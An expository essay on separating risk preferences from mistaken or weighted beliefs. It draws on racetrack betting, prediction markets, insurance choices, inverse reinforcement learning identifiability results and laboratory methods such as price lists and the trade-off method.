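Take a horse at 100/1 whose backers lose 61 per cent on average. It must win about one race in 259, since 0.39/101 ≈ 1/259. The first equation then gives $U(100) = 259$, where a straight line would give 101. The second gives $\pi(1/259) = 1/101$. (Snowberg and Wolfers also correct for the track's cut of each bet, which this example leaves out.)

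At every other level of odds, the observed frequency of wins also fixes one point on $U$ under the first explanation and one point on $\pi$ under the second. Both explanations therefore fit bets on the winner perfectly, however many races we add. The shapes of the curves don't help much in telling the explanations apart either, because a simple exponential curve fits the implied $U$ reasonably well and a standard weighting function from decision research fits the implied $\pi$ closely.

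### Bets on the order of finish

Racetracks also sell exactas, which pay if the bettor names the first two horses in the right order, quinellas, which pay if the bettor names the first two in either order, and trifectas, which require the first three in order. The win bets already fix $U$ and $\pi$, so each explanation has to predict the odds on these tickets without further adjustment.

Suppose horse A wins and horse B comes second. If $p_{B|A}$ is B's chance of coming second when A wins, the exacta's odds $E$ satisfy

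$$p_A\,p_{B|A}\,U(E) = 1 \qquad\text{or}\qquad \pi(p_A)\,\pi(p_{B|A})\,(E+1) = 1$$

The risk-lover on the left cares only about the ticket's overall chance and payout, so an exacta at 39/1 appeals to them as much as a single horse at 39/1. The bettor on the right judges the chance of each step separately. If neither step is a longshot, this bettor misjudges little, even when the whole ticket is very unlikely to pay.

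Suppose horse A has odds of 4/1 and horse B has odds of 9/1. Bettors lose about 18 per cent throughout this range, so they misjudge both horses to about the same degree. They act as if A's chance of winning were 1/5 and B's were 1/10. The other horses' chances then total 4/5, so if A wins, B has a (1/10)/(4/5) = 1/8 chance of coming second. The exacta on A then B therefore has a perceived chance of 1/5 × 1/8 = 1/40, or odds of 39/1. The exacta on B then A has a perceived chance of 1/10 × 2/9 = 1/45, or odds of 44/1. Adding the two gives the quinella a perceived chance of about 1 in 21.

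For the risk-lover, we can use the exponential curve that Snowberg and Wolfers fitted to the win bets, and the same rule for second place.

| Ticket | Distorted chances | Love of risk | Average odds in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first, B second | 39/1 | 33/1 | 39/1 |
| B first, A second | 44/1 | 36/1 | 44/1 |
| A and B in either order | 20/1 | 19/1 | 20/1 |

Risk-lovers would have bid the exactas down to shorter odds because they like long payouts wherever they find them.

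The risk-love explanation does even worse when applied to exactas and quinellas together. Given that A and B took the first two places, the odds on the two tickets imply a chance that A won. The records give only the odds of the winning exacta. If A won, that exacta was at 39/1, and the exponential curve gives A a chance of $U(20)/U(39)$, or 44 per cent. If B won, it was at 44/1, which gives B a chance of 37 per cent, so A's chance is 63 per cent. A's implied chance of winning is therefore higher in the races that A lost. Snowberg and Wolfers found this pattern in 60,288 races, using the curve taken directly from the win bets. When they regressed the results on each explanation's predictions, the coefficient was 0.63 for distorted probabilities and −0.59 for risk-love.

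They also compared the predicted and actual prices of each kind of ticket:

| Ticket | Number of races | Average error, love of risk | Average error, distorted chances | Distorted chances closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exacta | 197,551 | 34% | 28% | 58% of races |
| Quinella | 70,169 | 39% | 36% | 54% |
| Trifecta | 137,756 | 100% | 57% | 71% |

The rule for second place is an approximation, because a favourite that loses may have been injured, which would make it unlikely to come second. Estimating those chances from race results instead did not change the ranking of the two explanations. Distorted chances are therefore clearly the better explanation, but an average error of 28 to 57 per cent is not a good fit, and Snowberg and Wolfers found clear patterns at long odds that neither explains.

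### What the racetrack result rules out

The comparison depends on how bettors combine the two steps of an exacta. If they work out the ticket's overall chance correctly and then distort it, using $\pi(p_A\,p_{B|A})$, a ticket that pays once in 259 races would sell at 100/1 whether it was a bet on one horse or two. The risk-lover would pay the same price, because $U$ and $\pi$ both come from the same list of odds and win frequencies. The exotic bets therefore count against every theory in which only a ticket's overall chance and payout matter, including some theories of distorted probability.

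Snowberg and Wolfers also concede that $\pi$ may describe a preference. A bettor could know that a horse wins one race in 259 and still give that chance extra weight when choosing, perhaps because a longshot is more fun to hope for. This would not be a misperception, so showing the bettor the true frequencies would not change the choice.

The exotic bets provide a little evidence on this. Anyone with consistent beliefs, right or wrong, thinks the chance of "A then B" is the chance of A times the chance of B given A, so mistaken beliefs produce the step-by-step formula automatically. A bettor who knows the odds but weights them produces it only by weighting each step separately. That is an additional assumption, though Snowberg and Wolfers cite experiments in which people failed to combine the stages of a gamble.

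Both explanations also assume that all bettors are alike. *Estimating Risk Preferences in the Field* (Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues, 2018) reviews later work that drops this assumption. Gandhi and Serrano-Padial (2015) showed that risk-neutral bettors can produce the bias if they disagree about the chances of winning, because a longshot's odds then reflect the opinions of its few enthusiasts. They estimated that 70 per cent of bettors had roughly correct beliefs and 30 per cent had widely scattered ones. If so, the $\pi$ inferred from the odds may not describe any bettor.

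The newest evidence comes from Polymarket, where people trade tokens that pay a dollar if some event happens. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) examined 588 million trades in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*. Tokens bought for under 10 cents lost 19 cents per dollar spent, while those bought for 90 cents or more gained just under one cent. But the 19-cent loss is an imprecise estimate, and it becomes a 4-cent gain if each event counts equally.

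Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe conclude that neither love of risk nor misperception alone explains the returns at the extremes. One of their arguments is that prices below 10 cents differ from the true frequencies by at most about half a percentage point, while the gap reaches seven points in the middle of the range. This argument is weaker than it looks, because treating 1 in 259 as 1 in 101 more than doubles the probability but is an error of only 0.6 points. Their observation that sports markets show no such bias is harder to reconcile with a general human tendency to misjudge small chances.

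They argue against love of risk by pointing out that habitual longshot buyers lost about as much per dollar as everyone else (22 per cent against 20). This is evidence against the idea that a few enthusiasts bear most of the losses. It is weaker evidence about why people buy, since two people who buy the same token at the same price get the same return whatever their motives.

### Risk aversion as a pessimistic belief

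Risk attitude and belief can also explain the same choices outside gambling. For one common kind of risk aversion, we can state exactly which false belief would produce the same choice.

Suppose the traveller knows the odds, cares only about time, and has a disutility of $e^{\theta T}$ for a journey of $T$ minutes. This is the exponential curve from before, written for costs. The certainty equivalent of a risky journey is the sure journey that is equally bad:

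$$C = \frac{1}{\theta}\,\log \sum_x p(x)\,e^{\theta T(x)}$$

With θ = 0.02, the short cut averages 26 minutes but has a certainty equivalent of 30.4 minutes, so the traveller slightly prefers the main road, which always takes 30.

The same number is the solution to a different problem. Imagine a pessimist who can adopt any belief $q$ and looks for the one that makes the journey seem longest, but pays a penalty for moving away from the truth:

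$$C = \max_q \Big[\, \sum_x q(x)\,T(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{\theta}\,D(q\,\|\,p) \Big], \qquad D(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_x q(x) \log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

Here $D$ is the relative entropy, a measure of distance that is zero when $q$ equals $p$ and positive otherwise.

To prove the identity, let $Z$ be the sum inside the logarithm in the formula for $C$, and define the tilted belief

$$q^*(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{\theta T(x)}}{Z}$$

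Substituting this into the definition of relative entropy gives $D(q\,\|\,q^*) = D(q\,\|\,p) - \theta \sum_x q(x)T(x) + \log Z$. Dividing by θ and rearranging shows that the expression in square brackets equals $C - D(q\,\|\,q^*)/\theta$. Its maximum is $C$, reached when $q = q^*$.

For the short cut, the tilt multiplies the chance of each outcome by $e^{0.02T}$ and rescales, which raises the chance of a block from 0.1 to about 0.27. At that chance the average journey is 36.2 minutes and the penalty is 5.7, so the difference is again 30.4, allowing for rounding. A larger θ makes the penalty smaller, so a more risk-averse traveller corresponds to a more extreme pessimist.

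Economists have also proposed such models. Chambers, Liu and Wang (2024), in *A duality between utility transforms and probability distortions*, describe a theory by Bracha and Brown in which people choose the probabilities that make a prospect look best, subject to a penalty, usually relative entropy, for departing from the true ones. When the penalty is relative entropy, such a person behaves like a risk-lover with an exponential curve, the kind that roughly fitted the bets on the winner.

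A second family of models replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on how pessimistic the agent can be. A coherent risk measure assigns a single number to an uncertain cost and satisfies four conditions:

- A cost that is at least as high whatever happens never gets a lower number.
- Adding a sure amount to the cost adds the same amount to the number.
- Doubling the cost doubles the number.
- The number for two costs together is never more than the sum of their separate numbers.

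Artzner and colleagues proved in 1999 that, with finitely many outcomes, every such measure has the form

$$\rho(T) = \max_{q \in \mathcal{P}} \sum_x q(x)\,T(x)$$

for some set of beliefs $\mathcal{P}$. The agent takes the worst average over the set. If the set contains only the true probabilities, the agent is risk-neutral, and if it contains every possible belief, the agent considers only the worst outcome.

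Averaging the worst half of outcomes is one example. Out of 100 mornings on the short cut, the worst 50 are the 10 with a block and 40 clear ones, which average (10 × 80 + 40 × 20)/50 = 32 minutes. The corresponding set contains every belief that at most doubles the true chance of each outcome, and the worst of these puts the chance of a block at 0.2. This traveller therefore chooses between the two roads exactly as someone would who wrongly believes the chance of a block is 0.2.

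Changing the size of the delay separates the exponential traveller from the other two. Those two both treat the chance of a block as 0.2, so they would give up 12 sure minutes to eliminate the 60-minute delay and 6 to halve it. The exponential traveller would give up 10.4 minutes to eliminate it and 6.5 to halve it, because cutting the delay from 60 minutes to 30 matters more to this traveller than cutting it from 30 to zero. Barseghyan and colleagues apply the same reasoning to insurance in their review. Full cover is worth exactly twice as much as half cover if only the probabilities are distorted, and less than twice as much if the utility curve is concave. In principle, choices between no insurance and two levels of cover, at enough different prices, can therefore determine both the weight on a loss and a one-parameter utility curve.

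### When the bad event becomes good news

A pessimist's belief about an event depends on whether the event would be bad for them. Suppose the traveller sometimes visits a client, either by a train that always takes 75 minutes or by a road that usually takes 80. When something blocks the short cut, less traffic reaches this road and the drive takes only 20 minutes. Because a block now shortens the drive, the risk-averse traveller acts as if it were *less* likely than it is.

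| Traveller | Chance of a block, going to work | Short cut counts as | Chance of a block, visiting the client | Client's road counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, true odds | 0.10 | 26 | 0.10 | 74 |
| Exponential, θ = 0.02 | 0.27 | 30.4 | 0.03 | 76.4 |
| Averages the worst half | 0.20 | 32 | 0 | 80 |
| Wrongly believes one in five | 0.20 | 32 | 0.20 | 68 |

Both risk-averse travellers prefer the main road to work and the train to the client. No fixed belief can explain both choices if the traveller is risk-neutral and cares only about time, because preferring the main road requires a chance of a block above 1/6 and preferring the train requires one below 1/12. The mistaken traveller also takes the main road, but drives to the client. The ticket that paid out if the short cut was blocked relied on the same reversal.

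In general, a belief assigns a probability to an event whether its outcome is good or bad, while a risk-averse agent gives extra weight to whichever event has a bad outcome. If the same event is bad in every observed choice, an observer can't tell the two apart, however many choices they see.

A thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg has the same structure. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People prefer to draw from the first urn when red wins a prize, and still prefer it when black does. No single belief about the second urn explains both choices, but a set of beliefs does, if people judge each bet by the belief that makes it look worst. Here the set represents real uncertainty about the odds. But the same formula also describes an agent that knows the odds and dislikes risk, so we can't tell from an inferred set which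 kind of agent made the choices.

### Learning the set of beliefs from behaviour

Majumdar and colleagues (2017) based an inverse reinforcement learning method on this representation. Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017) extended it in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*. The observer infers the set $\mathcal{P}$ instead of choosing a particular risk measure in advance.

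In the simplest version, the observer knows the costs and starts with a set of every possible belief, and each observed choice removes some. Bad-news choices limit the set from above. If the traveller takes the short cut when a sure 35 minutes is available, the worst average over the set can't exceed 35 minutes, which rules out any belief that puts the probability of a block above 1/4. Good-news choices limit the set from below. If the traveller drives to the client when the alternative is a sure 78 minutes, that rules out any belief that puts the probability below 1/30.

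Singh and colleagues use the same principle for continuous actions such as steering and braking. For each action, they calculate the highest worst-case cost at which it could still have been optimal, and discard the beliefs that imply a higher cost. In a simulation with three possible outcomes, about 20 demonstrations gave a close approximation to the true set of beliefs. They also prove that, under fairly strict conditions on the costs, an observer with unlimited demonstrations can predict every action the expert takes.

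When the trade-off weights are unknown too, probabilities and weights appear only as products, as they did when the traveller's stake and belief were both uncertain. The method first learns these products, which are enough to predict behaviour. To separate the probabilities from the weights, it arranges the products in a table with a row for each outcome and a column for each feature. The probabilities add up to one and the weights are scaled to do the same, so the row totals give the probabilities and the column totals give the weights. This works only if each weight is the same in every outcome, which is Savage's assumption again. The assumption would fail for the doctor who minds lost minutes more on blocked mornings. Even when it holds, Singh and colleagues warn that recovery is only approximate, though in a simulation with 200 demonstrations the estimated weights clustered near the true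 ones.

Singh and colleagues tested a more elaborate version on ten people in a driving simulator. Each person had to follow another car as closely as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds that car did nothing, sped up or braked, each with probability 0.3, or changed lanes with probability 0.1. The participants knew the four manoeuvres but not the probabilities. The method learned from one minute of driving and predicted the next. They compared it with a standard risk-neutral model that used the true probabilities.

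Allowing for risk reduced the error in the predicted distance between the cars for all ten drivers, by 3 to 22 per cent. For speed, the effect ranged from a negligible increase in error to a 23 per cent reduction. The gains were largest for the more cautious drivers. The two models did about equally well for a driver who followed closely and seemed risk-neutral.

This is good evidence that the standard model is wrong for some people, but it doesn't show that risk aversion is the reason. The most cautious driver stayed about six car lengths back, and the inferred set put the chance of braking between 0.5 and 0.85, which excludes the true value of 0.3. If the driver had known the odds and merely been averse to risk, the set would have included the true value. When every probability in the set is too high, a gamble that pays off if the leader brakes looks better than its true average, and a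 risk-averse person who knows the odds never values a gamble above its true average. Taken literally, the estimate describes a driver who thought braking was much more common than it was and was also unsure how common.

Taking it that literally would be unwise, because the method needs situations in which the leader's braking helps the follower, such as when the follower has dropped too far behind, to put a lower limit on the set. One minute of cautious driving contains few informative ones. The model's worst predictions for this driver came when the cars were five or six lengths apart. Singh and colleagues attribute these errors to overfitting and suggest collecting more data. They do not compare their model with a risk-neutral driver who has a single mistaken belief. Such a driver is the special case of their model in which the set contains one belief, and it might account for much of the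 improvement.

The weights also depended on the choice of model. For a driver who seemed to expect little braking but to be unsure about acceleration, not falling behind had 23 per cent of the total weight in the risk-neutral model and 64 per cent in the risk-sensitive model.

### Weighting or misperception

Suppose the observer has ruled out a curved utility and is sure that the traveller acts as if the chance of a block were 0.2. As with the bettors, the traveller could hold a false belief or could know the true chance of 0.1 and give it extra weight. An experimenter can largely avoid this problem by announcing the odds, but an economist who studies insurance records can't. If the records imply a 3 per cent chance of a claim and customers behave as if it were 7 per cent, either explanation is possible.

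Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2013), in *Distinguishing Probability Weighting from Risk Misperceptions in Field Data*, show why most such data can't settle the matter. If a loss either happens or doesn't, the customer values a policy at

$$\omega\,u(\text{loss}) + (1-\omega)\,u(\text{no loss})$$

and the data reveal only the number ω for each true probability. It could be a mistaken belief, a weight on a correct belief, or a mixture. Someone who thinks a 10 per cent chance is 15 per cent, and then weights 15 per cent as 20, has the same ω as someone who makes the whole jump in one step. The later review adds disappointment to the list. A person who knows the odds but finds it especially painful when things turn out worse than expected can also act as if 10 per cent were 20.

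With more than two outcomes, the explanations can come apart. In the usual modern theory, the weight on an outcome depends on its rank. If loss 1 is the worst outcome and loss 2 the next worst, with true probabilities $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, then

$$\omega_1 = \pi(\mu_1), \qquad \omega_2 = \pi(\mu_1 + \mu_2) - \pi(\mu_1)$$

The weights change when the ranking of outcomes changes, but a mistaken belief about a loss stays the same whether or not that loss is the worst outcome.

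Insurance deductibles provide such a change. A deductible is the part of a loss that the customer pays, and someone with two policies chooses one for each. Barseghyan and colleagues use a weighting function based on earlier estimates, $\pi(\mu) = 0.061 + 1.186\mu - 2.634\mu^2$. If each loss has a 9.1 per cent chance, the loss with the larger deductible gets a weight of 14.7 per cent and the other gets only 4.2 per cent. Raising one deductible above the other makes that loss the more costly one and more than triples its weight, which discourages people from choosing unequal deductibles. Someone who instead believes that each loss has a 14.7 per cent chance has no such reason to keep the deductibles equal.

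To see how large the effect might be, Barseghyan and colleagues simulated 5,000 customers who misperceived probabilities and 5,000 who weighted them. Each customer chose a deductible of $100, $250, $500 or $1,000 on each of two policies. The curvature of utility was set so that the two groups were about equally cautious overall. The correlation between a customer's two deductibles was 0.05 under misperception and 0.70 under weighting. Even when they fitted the misperception model's beliefs, curvature and noise to the choices of the weighting customers, it predicted a correlation of only 0.03.

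Reversing a two-outcome gamble, as on the road to the client, is a less reliable test because many weighting functions exaggerate rare events whether they are good or bad. If the traveller weights 0.1 as 0.2 and 0.9 as 0.8, a block gets a weight of 0.2 on the way to work and 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 on the way to the client. A fixed false belief that a block has probability 0.2 would give the same weights. A gamble with three outcomes avoids this coincidence, because the weights on two separate losses then add up to more than the weight on suffering one or the other.

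The deductible test used simulated customers, but real ones might choose equal deductibles out of habit or because an agent suggested it. The test also requires people to consider both policies together. A household that insures its car in March and its home in October may consider each separately, and then each decision again has only two outcomes.

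## What varied lotteries and changed environments reveal

In a single environment, any money weight *m* and danger weight *w* with 4*m* + *w* = 2 fitted the courier's choices. After the roadworks, which make both roads equally punctual, the highway's lead is 3*m* + *w*. If the courier now takes the highway two times in three, that lead must be 1. Only *m* = 1 and *w* = −2 satisfy both 4*m* + *w* = 2 and 3*m* + *w* = 1.

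Observing the agent in other environments narrows the candidate explanations in the same way. The observer keeps only the explanations that fit the agent's behaviour in every environment. The true explanation is always among them, provided it was a candidate at the start and the agent's preferences stay the same throughout.

More data can make the inference worse if the observer's hypotheses exclude the truth. Suppose the courier with weights 1 and −2 hasn't heard about the roadworks and still takes the highway four times in five. An observer who assumes the courier knows about them will conclude that 3*m* + *w* = 2. The lines now cross at *m* = 0 and *w* = 2, so the observer becomes certain that the courier is indifferent to money and enjoys danger. With data from only the first environment, the observer would still have considered the right weights possible.

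### Two environments for a soft-max agent

Cao and colleagues prove a general version of the roadworks argument. In one environment, any state values $V$ give a reward that fits the policy. With two environments, the observer can write the same reward in two ways:

$$\sigma \log \pi_1(a|s) + V_1(s) - \beta_1 \sum_{s'} p_1(s'|s,a)V_1(s') = \sigma \log \pi_2(a|s) + V_2(s) - \beta_2 \sum_{s'} p_2(s'|s,a)V_2(s')$$

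With $n$ states and $k$ actions, this gives $nk$ equations in $2n$ unknown values. One unknown always remains, because adding a constant to every reward never changes behaviour. Cao and colleagues call the two environments value-distinguishing if the equation

$$w_1(s) - \beta_1 \sum_{s'} p_1(s'|s,a)w_1(s') = w_2(s) - \beta_2 \sum_{s'} p_2(s'|s,a)w_2(s')$$

can hold for every state and action only when $w_1$ or $w_2$ is constant. In that case, at most one reward fits both policies, up to a constant. The observer must know the transition probabilities, the discount factors and the noise level, and the agent must be risk-neutral with correct beliefs.

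Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this condition into one that a computer can check. They stack the blocks $(I - \beta_1 P^1_a \;\; I - \beta_2 P^2_a)$ for all actions into one matrix, where $P^1_a$ and $P^2_a$ are the transition probability tables for action $a$ in the two environments. The reward is unique up to a constant exactly when the rank of this matrix, the number of independent equations it contains, is $2n - 1$. For the courier before and after the roadworks, the rank is 3, as required.

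Some changes to an environment do not help distinguish the candidates. If heavy traffic lowers both roads' chances of an on-time start by 0.1, the highway's advantage in punctuality is unchanged, and every candidate still predicts that the courier takes it 80 per cent of the time. Other changes distinguish the candidates in theory but are too small to be useful. If the roadworks lower the highway's chance only from 0.75 to 0.70, the money-lover takes it 79 per cent of the time and the danger-lover 80 per cent. An observer would need about 5,000 deliveries to tell these rates apart with reasonable confidence, compared with a few dozen for 67 and 80 per cent.

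A second environment can also show that the model is wrong, because the combined equations may have no solution. Every candidate that fits the courier's original behaviour predicts that, after the roadworks, the courier takes the highway equally often whether on time or late. If the courier took it more often when late, no reward would fit both environments. But the courier who hasn't heard about the roadworks also takes the highway equally often in both cases, so this test doesn't detect the outdated belief.

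Two agents with the same reward but different patience can substitute for two environments. With a discount factor of 0.9 instead of ½, the money-lover would take the highway 87 per cent of the time and the danger-lover would still take it 80 per cent of the time. An observer would probably struggle to find such a pair in practice, because they would need to know both discount factors and that the rewards match.

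A deadline may be more practical. Only the immediate reward matters on the last delivery of a shift if nothing afterwards depends on being late. The money-lover then takes the highway 67 per cent of the time, just as after the roadworks. Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour before a known end point can determine the reward up to a constant in a single environment. The reward must be the same at every step, the observer must know what the agent receives at the end, and the possible sequences of actions must vary enough in how long they keep the agent in each state. The agent must also be able to reach every state after some common number of steps. Many jobs have shifts, so an observer could collect such data, but a courier who is tired by the last delivery may have different preferences than in the morning.

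### Designing environments for an agent that never errs

Two environments can be enough for a soft-max agent because the frequency of each action shows how strongly the agent prefers it. By contrast, an agent that always takes the best action reveals only which action is best. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) study how much an experimenter can learn about such an agent by choosing its environments. They assume that the reward depends only on the state, and they accept that no experiment can determine the reward's unit or zero.

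In one example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square *x*. It may care only about *x*, or it may also get a smaller reward at a square *y* on the way. The experimenter can move the walls so that *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* at most four. If the agent now goes to *y*, then *y* is rewarding, and the distances limit how much better *x* can be.

An experimenter with complete control over the transitions can measure how much the agent values every state. They first let the agent choose between pairs of states, as in a knockout tournament, to find the best and the worst. For each remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying there for good and a gamble that sends it permanently to the best or the worst state. If the agent is indifferent when the chance of the best state is 0.3, the state being tested is worth 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each choice halves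 the range of possible values, and one environment can contain a gamble for every state at once. With 100 states and a precision of 0.01, the procedure takes about 20 environments.

These gambles measure the reward only if the agent is risk-neutral. Suppose the agent has square-root utility over its return, and the worst and best states have rewards of 0 and 1. The agent is then indifferent between a state with a true reward of 0.25 and an even chance of the best or worst state, since √0.25 = 0.5, and the experimenter records a reward of 0.5. As with any one-step choice, more gambles of this kind would not expose the error.

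Amin and Singh considered complete control unrealistic, so they also simulated an experimenter who could only build walls in a ten-by-ten grid. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. Their algorithm chose each maze to rule out as many of the remaining candidate rewards as possible, whatever the agent did. After 25 mazes, its largest error on any square averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that chose mazes at random. With a single maze, the error was above 5 even for the best maze and settings they tried. An animal laboratory could build such mazes, but the simulated agent never made a mistake and always knew where the walls were.

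### Good predictions without a unique reward

In some problems, no number of environments is enough to determine the reward. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any problem with an exogenous variable, which changes over time regardless of what the agent does. For example, adding 10 to the reward of both roads whenever the sun shines doesn't change any of the courier's decisions, because the courier can't choose the weather. We therefore can't infer from road choices how much the courier likes sunshine.

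The observer can predict which road the courier will take without knowing how much the courier likes sunshine. Rolland and colleagues show that every reward that fits the observed agents also gives the optimal policy in a new environment exactly when observing an agent there would not rule out any more rewards. They tested this on a grid where the wind pushes the agent one extra step. Observing four agents under different wind patterns did not identify the reward, and observing more agents did not narrow the candidates further. But a reward that fitted all four agents produced the optimal policy under a new wind pattern. Such predictions hold only while the agent cannot control the variable in question, here sunshine. If the courier could move to a sunnier city, the unknown liking for sunshine would matter.

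Rolland and colleagues' other test used a standard model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates. Observing two simulated firms gave a rank of 552, short of the 799 needed to identify the reward, but this was enough to predict behaviour when productivity was far more volatile. When they also assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment, they recovered the weights exactly. Without that assumption, more data of the same kind might never have identified the reward.

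Rolland and colleagues suggest that an observer could follow one agent whose environment changes over time, instead of looking for several agents with the same reward. Financial markets provide many such changes. The approach requires the agent to notice each change and adapt to it correctly.

### All environments and one utility curve

In *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, Lazzati and Metelli show that behaviour in every environment determines the utility curve. This result requires the most data. The observer must know the reward and see every deterministic optimal policy for every possible combination of transition probabilities and rewards. The problem must have at least three states, two actions and two decisions.

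A simple gamble shows why this much data is sufficient. Let the agent choose between a sure total of $y$ and a chance $q$ of the highest total $H$, with nothing otherwise. Since $U(0) = 0$ and $U(H) = H$, the gamble has an expected utility of $qH$. The agent is indifferent when

$$q = \frac{U(y)}{H}$$

so the value of $q$ at which both choices are optimal gives one point on the curve, and varying $y$ gives the rest. Nobody can observe an agent in infinitely many environments, but ten yes-or-no answers would locate one point to within a thousandth of the scale. A few dozen questions could therefore give a good sketch of the curve for a person who never made mistakes and accepted the stated odds.

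| Result | Beliefs | Risk attitude | What the data determine | Can an observer collect the data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Correct | Risk-neutral | The reward, up to a constant | Yes, if the environment changes enough and the agent knows it |
| Amin and Singh | Correct | Risk-neutral | The reward of each state, up to its unit and zero | Partly, in mazes or computer games |
| Rolland and colleagues | Correct | Risk-neutral | The policy in some new environments | Yes, if several agents share a reward or one agent adapts to changes |
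| Lazzati and Metelli | Correct | Any increasing curve | The curve, if the observer knows the reward | Only approximately |

All four results assume that the agent's beliefs are correct. The intersection would shrink much less if the agent could believe anything about each new environment. The usual remedy is to tell the agent the odds, which are easier to state for a lottery than for events on a road.

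### Choosing the next question

A financial adviser can't ask a client thousands of questions. *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* (Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal, 2023) presents a method, intended for automated advisers, that chooses each question based on the earlier answers. It starts with a finite list of candidates, each consisting of a cost for every outcome and a risk measure that mixes the average cost with the average of the worst cases. The main test had 36 candidates, made by combining three cost functions with 12 risk measures.

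After each answer, the method calculates how much unnecessary cost the person's choice would involve if a given candidate were true. Cheng and colleagues call this the regret. A candidate's weight is proportional to

$$e^{-k \times \text{total regret so far}}$$

where $k$ sets how quickly the method learns. The true candidate never accumulates any regret if the person always chooses correctly.

One version of the method then looks for the question that best separates the two leading candidates. Suppose the traveller averages either the worst half of mornings, which makes the short cut count as 32 minutes, or the worst 30 per cent, which makes it count as 40. A choice between the short cut and a sure journey of *t* minutes separates the candidates if *t* is between 32 and 40. The method picks the question with the largest product of the two regrets, which is (*t* − 32)(40 − *t*), so it offers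 36 minutes. A sure 33 minutes would also separate them in theory, but a traveller who averages the worst half of mornings would hardly care which option they took.

Cheng and colleagues prove that random questions eventually identify the true candidate if it is on the list and there are at least three outcomes with different costs. With only two outcomes, everyone prefers the option less likely to give the worse one, whatever their attitude to risk. In simulations, random questions took up to 5,000 rounds, while the designed questions needed far fewer. A larger $k$ made the method faster still but could lead it to settle on the wrong candidate.

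The simulated clients always gave the best answer for their preferences, which real clients don't. The candidate models also left out many plausible clients. The three cost functions only rearranged the costs 0, ½ and 1 among the outcomes, so the method would have attributed caution caused by a curved utility to some level of concern for the worst cases. When Cheng and colleagues left the true risk measure off the list, the designed questions led to the nearest candidate. That may be good enough for choosing a portfolio, but it wouldn't warn the client's adviser that the model was wrong.

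### Price lists and the trade-off method

Laboratory experimenters usually tell participants the odds and pay them real money. The most popular design is the price list, whose standard form Charles Holt and Susan Laury introduced in 2002. *A Non-Parametric Test of Risk Aversion* (Goeree and García-Pola, 2023) uses a version in which participants make ten choices between a safe lottery that pays $21 or $16 and a risky one that pays $38.50 or $1. The chance of the larger prize is the same for both lotteries and rises from 10 per cent in the first choice to 100 per cent in the last.

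At 40 per cent, the safe lottery pays $18 on average and the risky one $16. At 50 per cent, the averages are $18.50 and $19.75. A risk-neutral person therefore makes four safe choices and then switches. Researchers treat more safe choices as a sign of risk aversion, and usually convert the number into the parameter *r* of the power utility

$$u(x) = \frac{x^{1-r}}{1-r}$$

Six safe choices imply that *r* is between 0.37 and 0.64. But a person who values every dollar equally would also make six safe choices if they treated a 60 per cent chance as 45 per cent and a 70 per cent chance as 50 per cent. Choices from this list therefore can't distinguish a curved utility from distorted probabilities.

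Peter Wakker and Daniel Deneffe solved this problem in 1996 with the trade-off method, which measures utility without requiring the observer to know how people treat probabilities. Take any uncertain event, such as a particular horse winning a race. Ask what prize *x* would make these two bets equally attractive:

- $100 if the horse wins and $25 if it loses
- *x* if the horse wins and $16 if it loses

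Suppose the answer is $144. Now replace the $100 in the upper bet with $144 and ask again, and suppose the answer is $196. If $w$ is the weight that the person gives to the horse winning, the two answers mean that

$$w\,[U(144) - U(100)] = (1-w)\,[U(25) - U(16)]$$

$$w\,[U(196) - U(144)] = (1-w)\,[U(25) - U(16)]$$

The right-hand sides are the same, so the weight cancels and $U(196) - U(144) = U(144) - U(100)$. Going from $100 to $144 adds as much utility as going from $144 to $196. The first step is $44 and the second is $52, so the utility curve is flattening. If the curve were straight, the two steps would be equal in dollars at any weight. These answers come from a person with square-root utility who gives the win a weight of one third, but the observer can detect the flattening without knowing that weight, or whether it reflects a belief or a distortion of the true odds.

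The method therefore separates curvature from both beliefs and probability weighting. Like any method based on one-step choices, it can't show how much of the curvature comes from the reward and how much from the attitude to risk. Errors also accumulate, since each answer becomes part of the next question. If the experimenter pays out on one of the bets, a participant who realises that a higher first answer makes the later bets more valuable can gain by exaggerating.

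### When choices are noisy

People don't always give the same answer to the same question. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, cite evidence that choices between risky options are consistent about 75 to 85 per cent of the time. To account for this, most researchers add noise to a utility model, as the soft-max rule does, and estimate the utility curve and the noise together.

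The result can be a model in which the more risk-averse person takes more risks. *Risk Aversion Reversals* (Sung and Wincelberg, 2026) gives the example of Anne and Bob, who both have power utility. Anne is more risk-averse (*r* is 0.8 for her and 0.3 for him) and her choices are less noisy. Each chooses between a sure amount and a lottery that pays one of two other amounts with equal probability. The table gives the probability that each of them chooses the sure amount, first at the stakes shown and then with every amount tripled.

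| Sure amount or gamble | Anne | Bob | Anne, tripled | Bob, tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, or 4 and 12 | 60% | 57% | 62% | 65% |
| 10, or 4 and 16 | 65% | 62% | 69% | 74% |
| 14, or 6 and 22 | 64% | 63% | 68% | 77% |

Anne plays safe more often than Bob at the original stakes, as we would expect, but less often than he does at triple stakes. In these models, the probability of a choice depends on the difference in utility between the options. Tripling the stakes multiplies that difference by 3^0.7, or about 2.2, for Bob, but by only 3^0.2, or about 1.2, for Anne, because her utility curve flattens faster. The noise stays the same, so it now affects her choices more than his.

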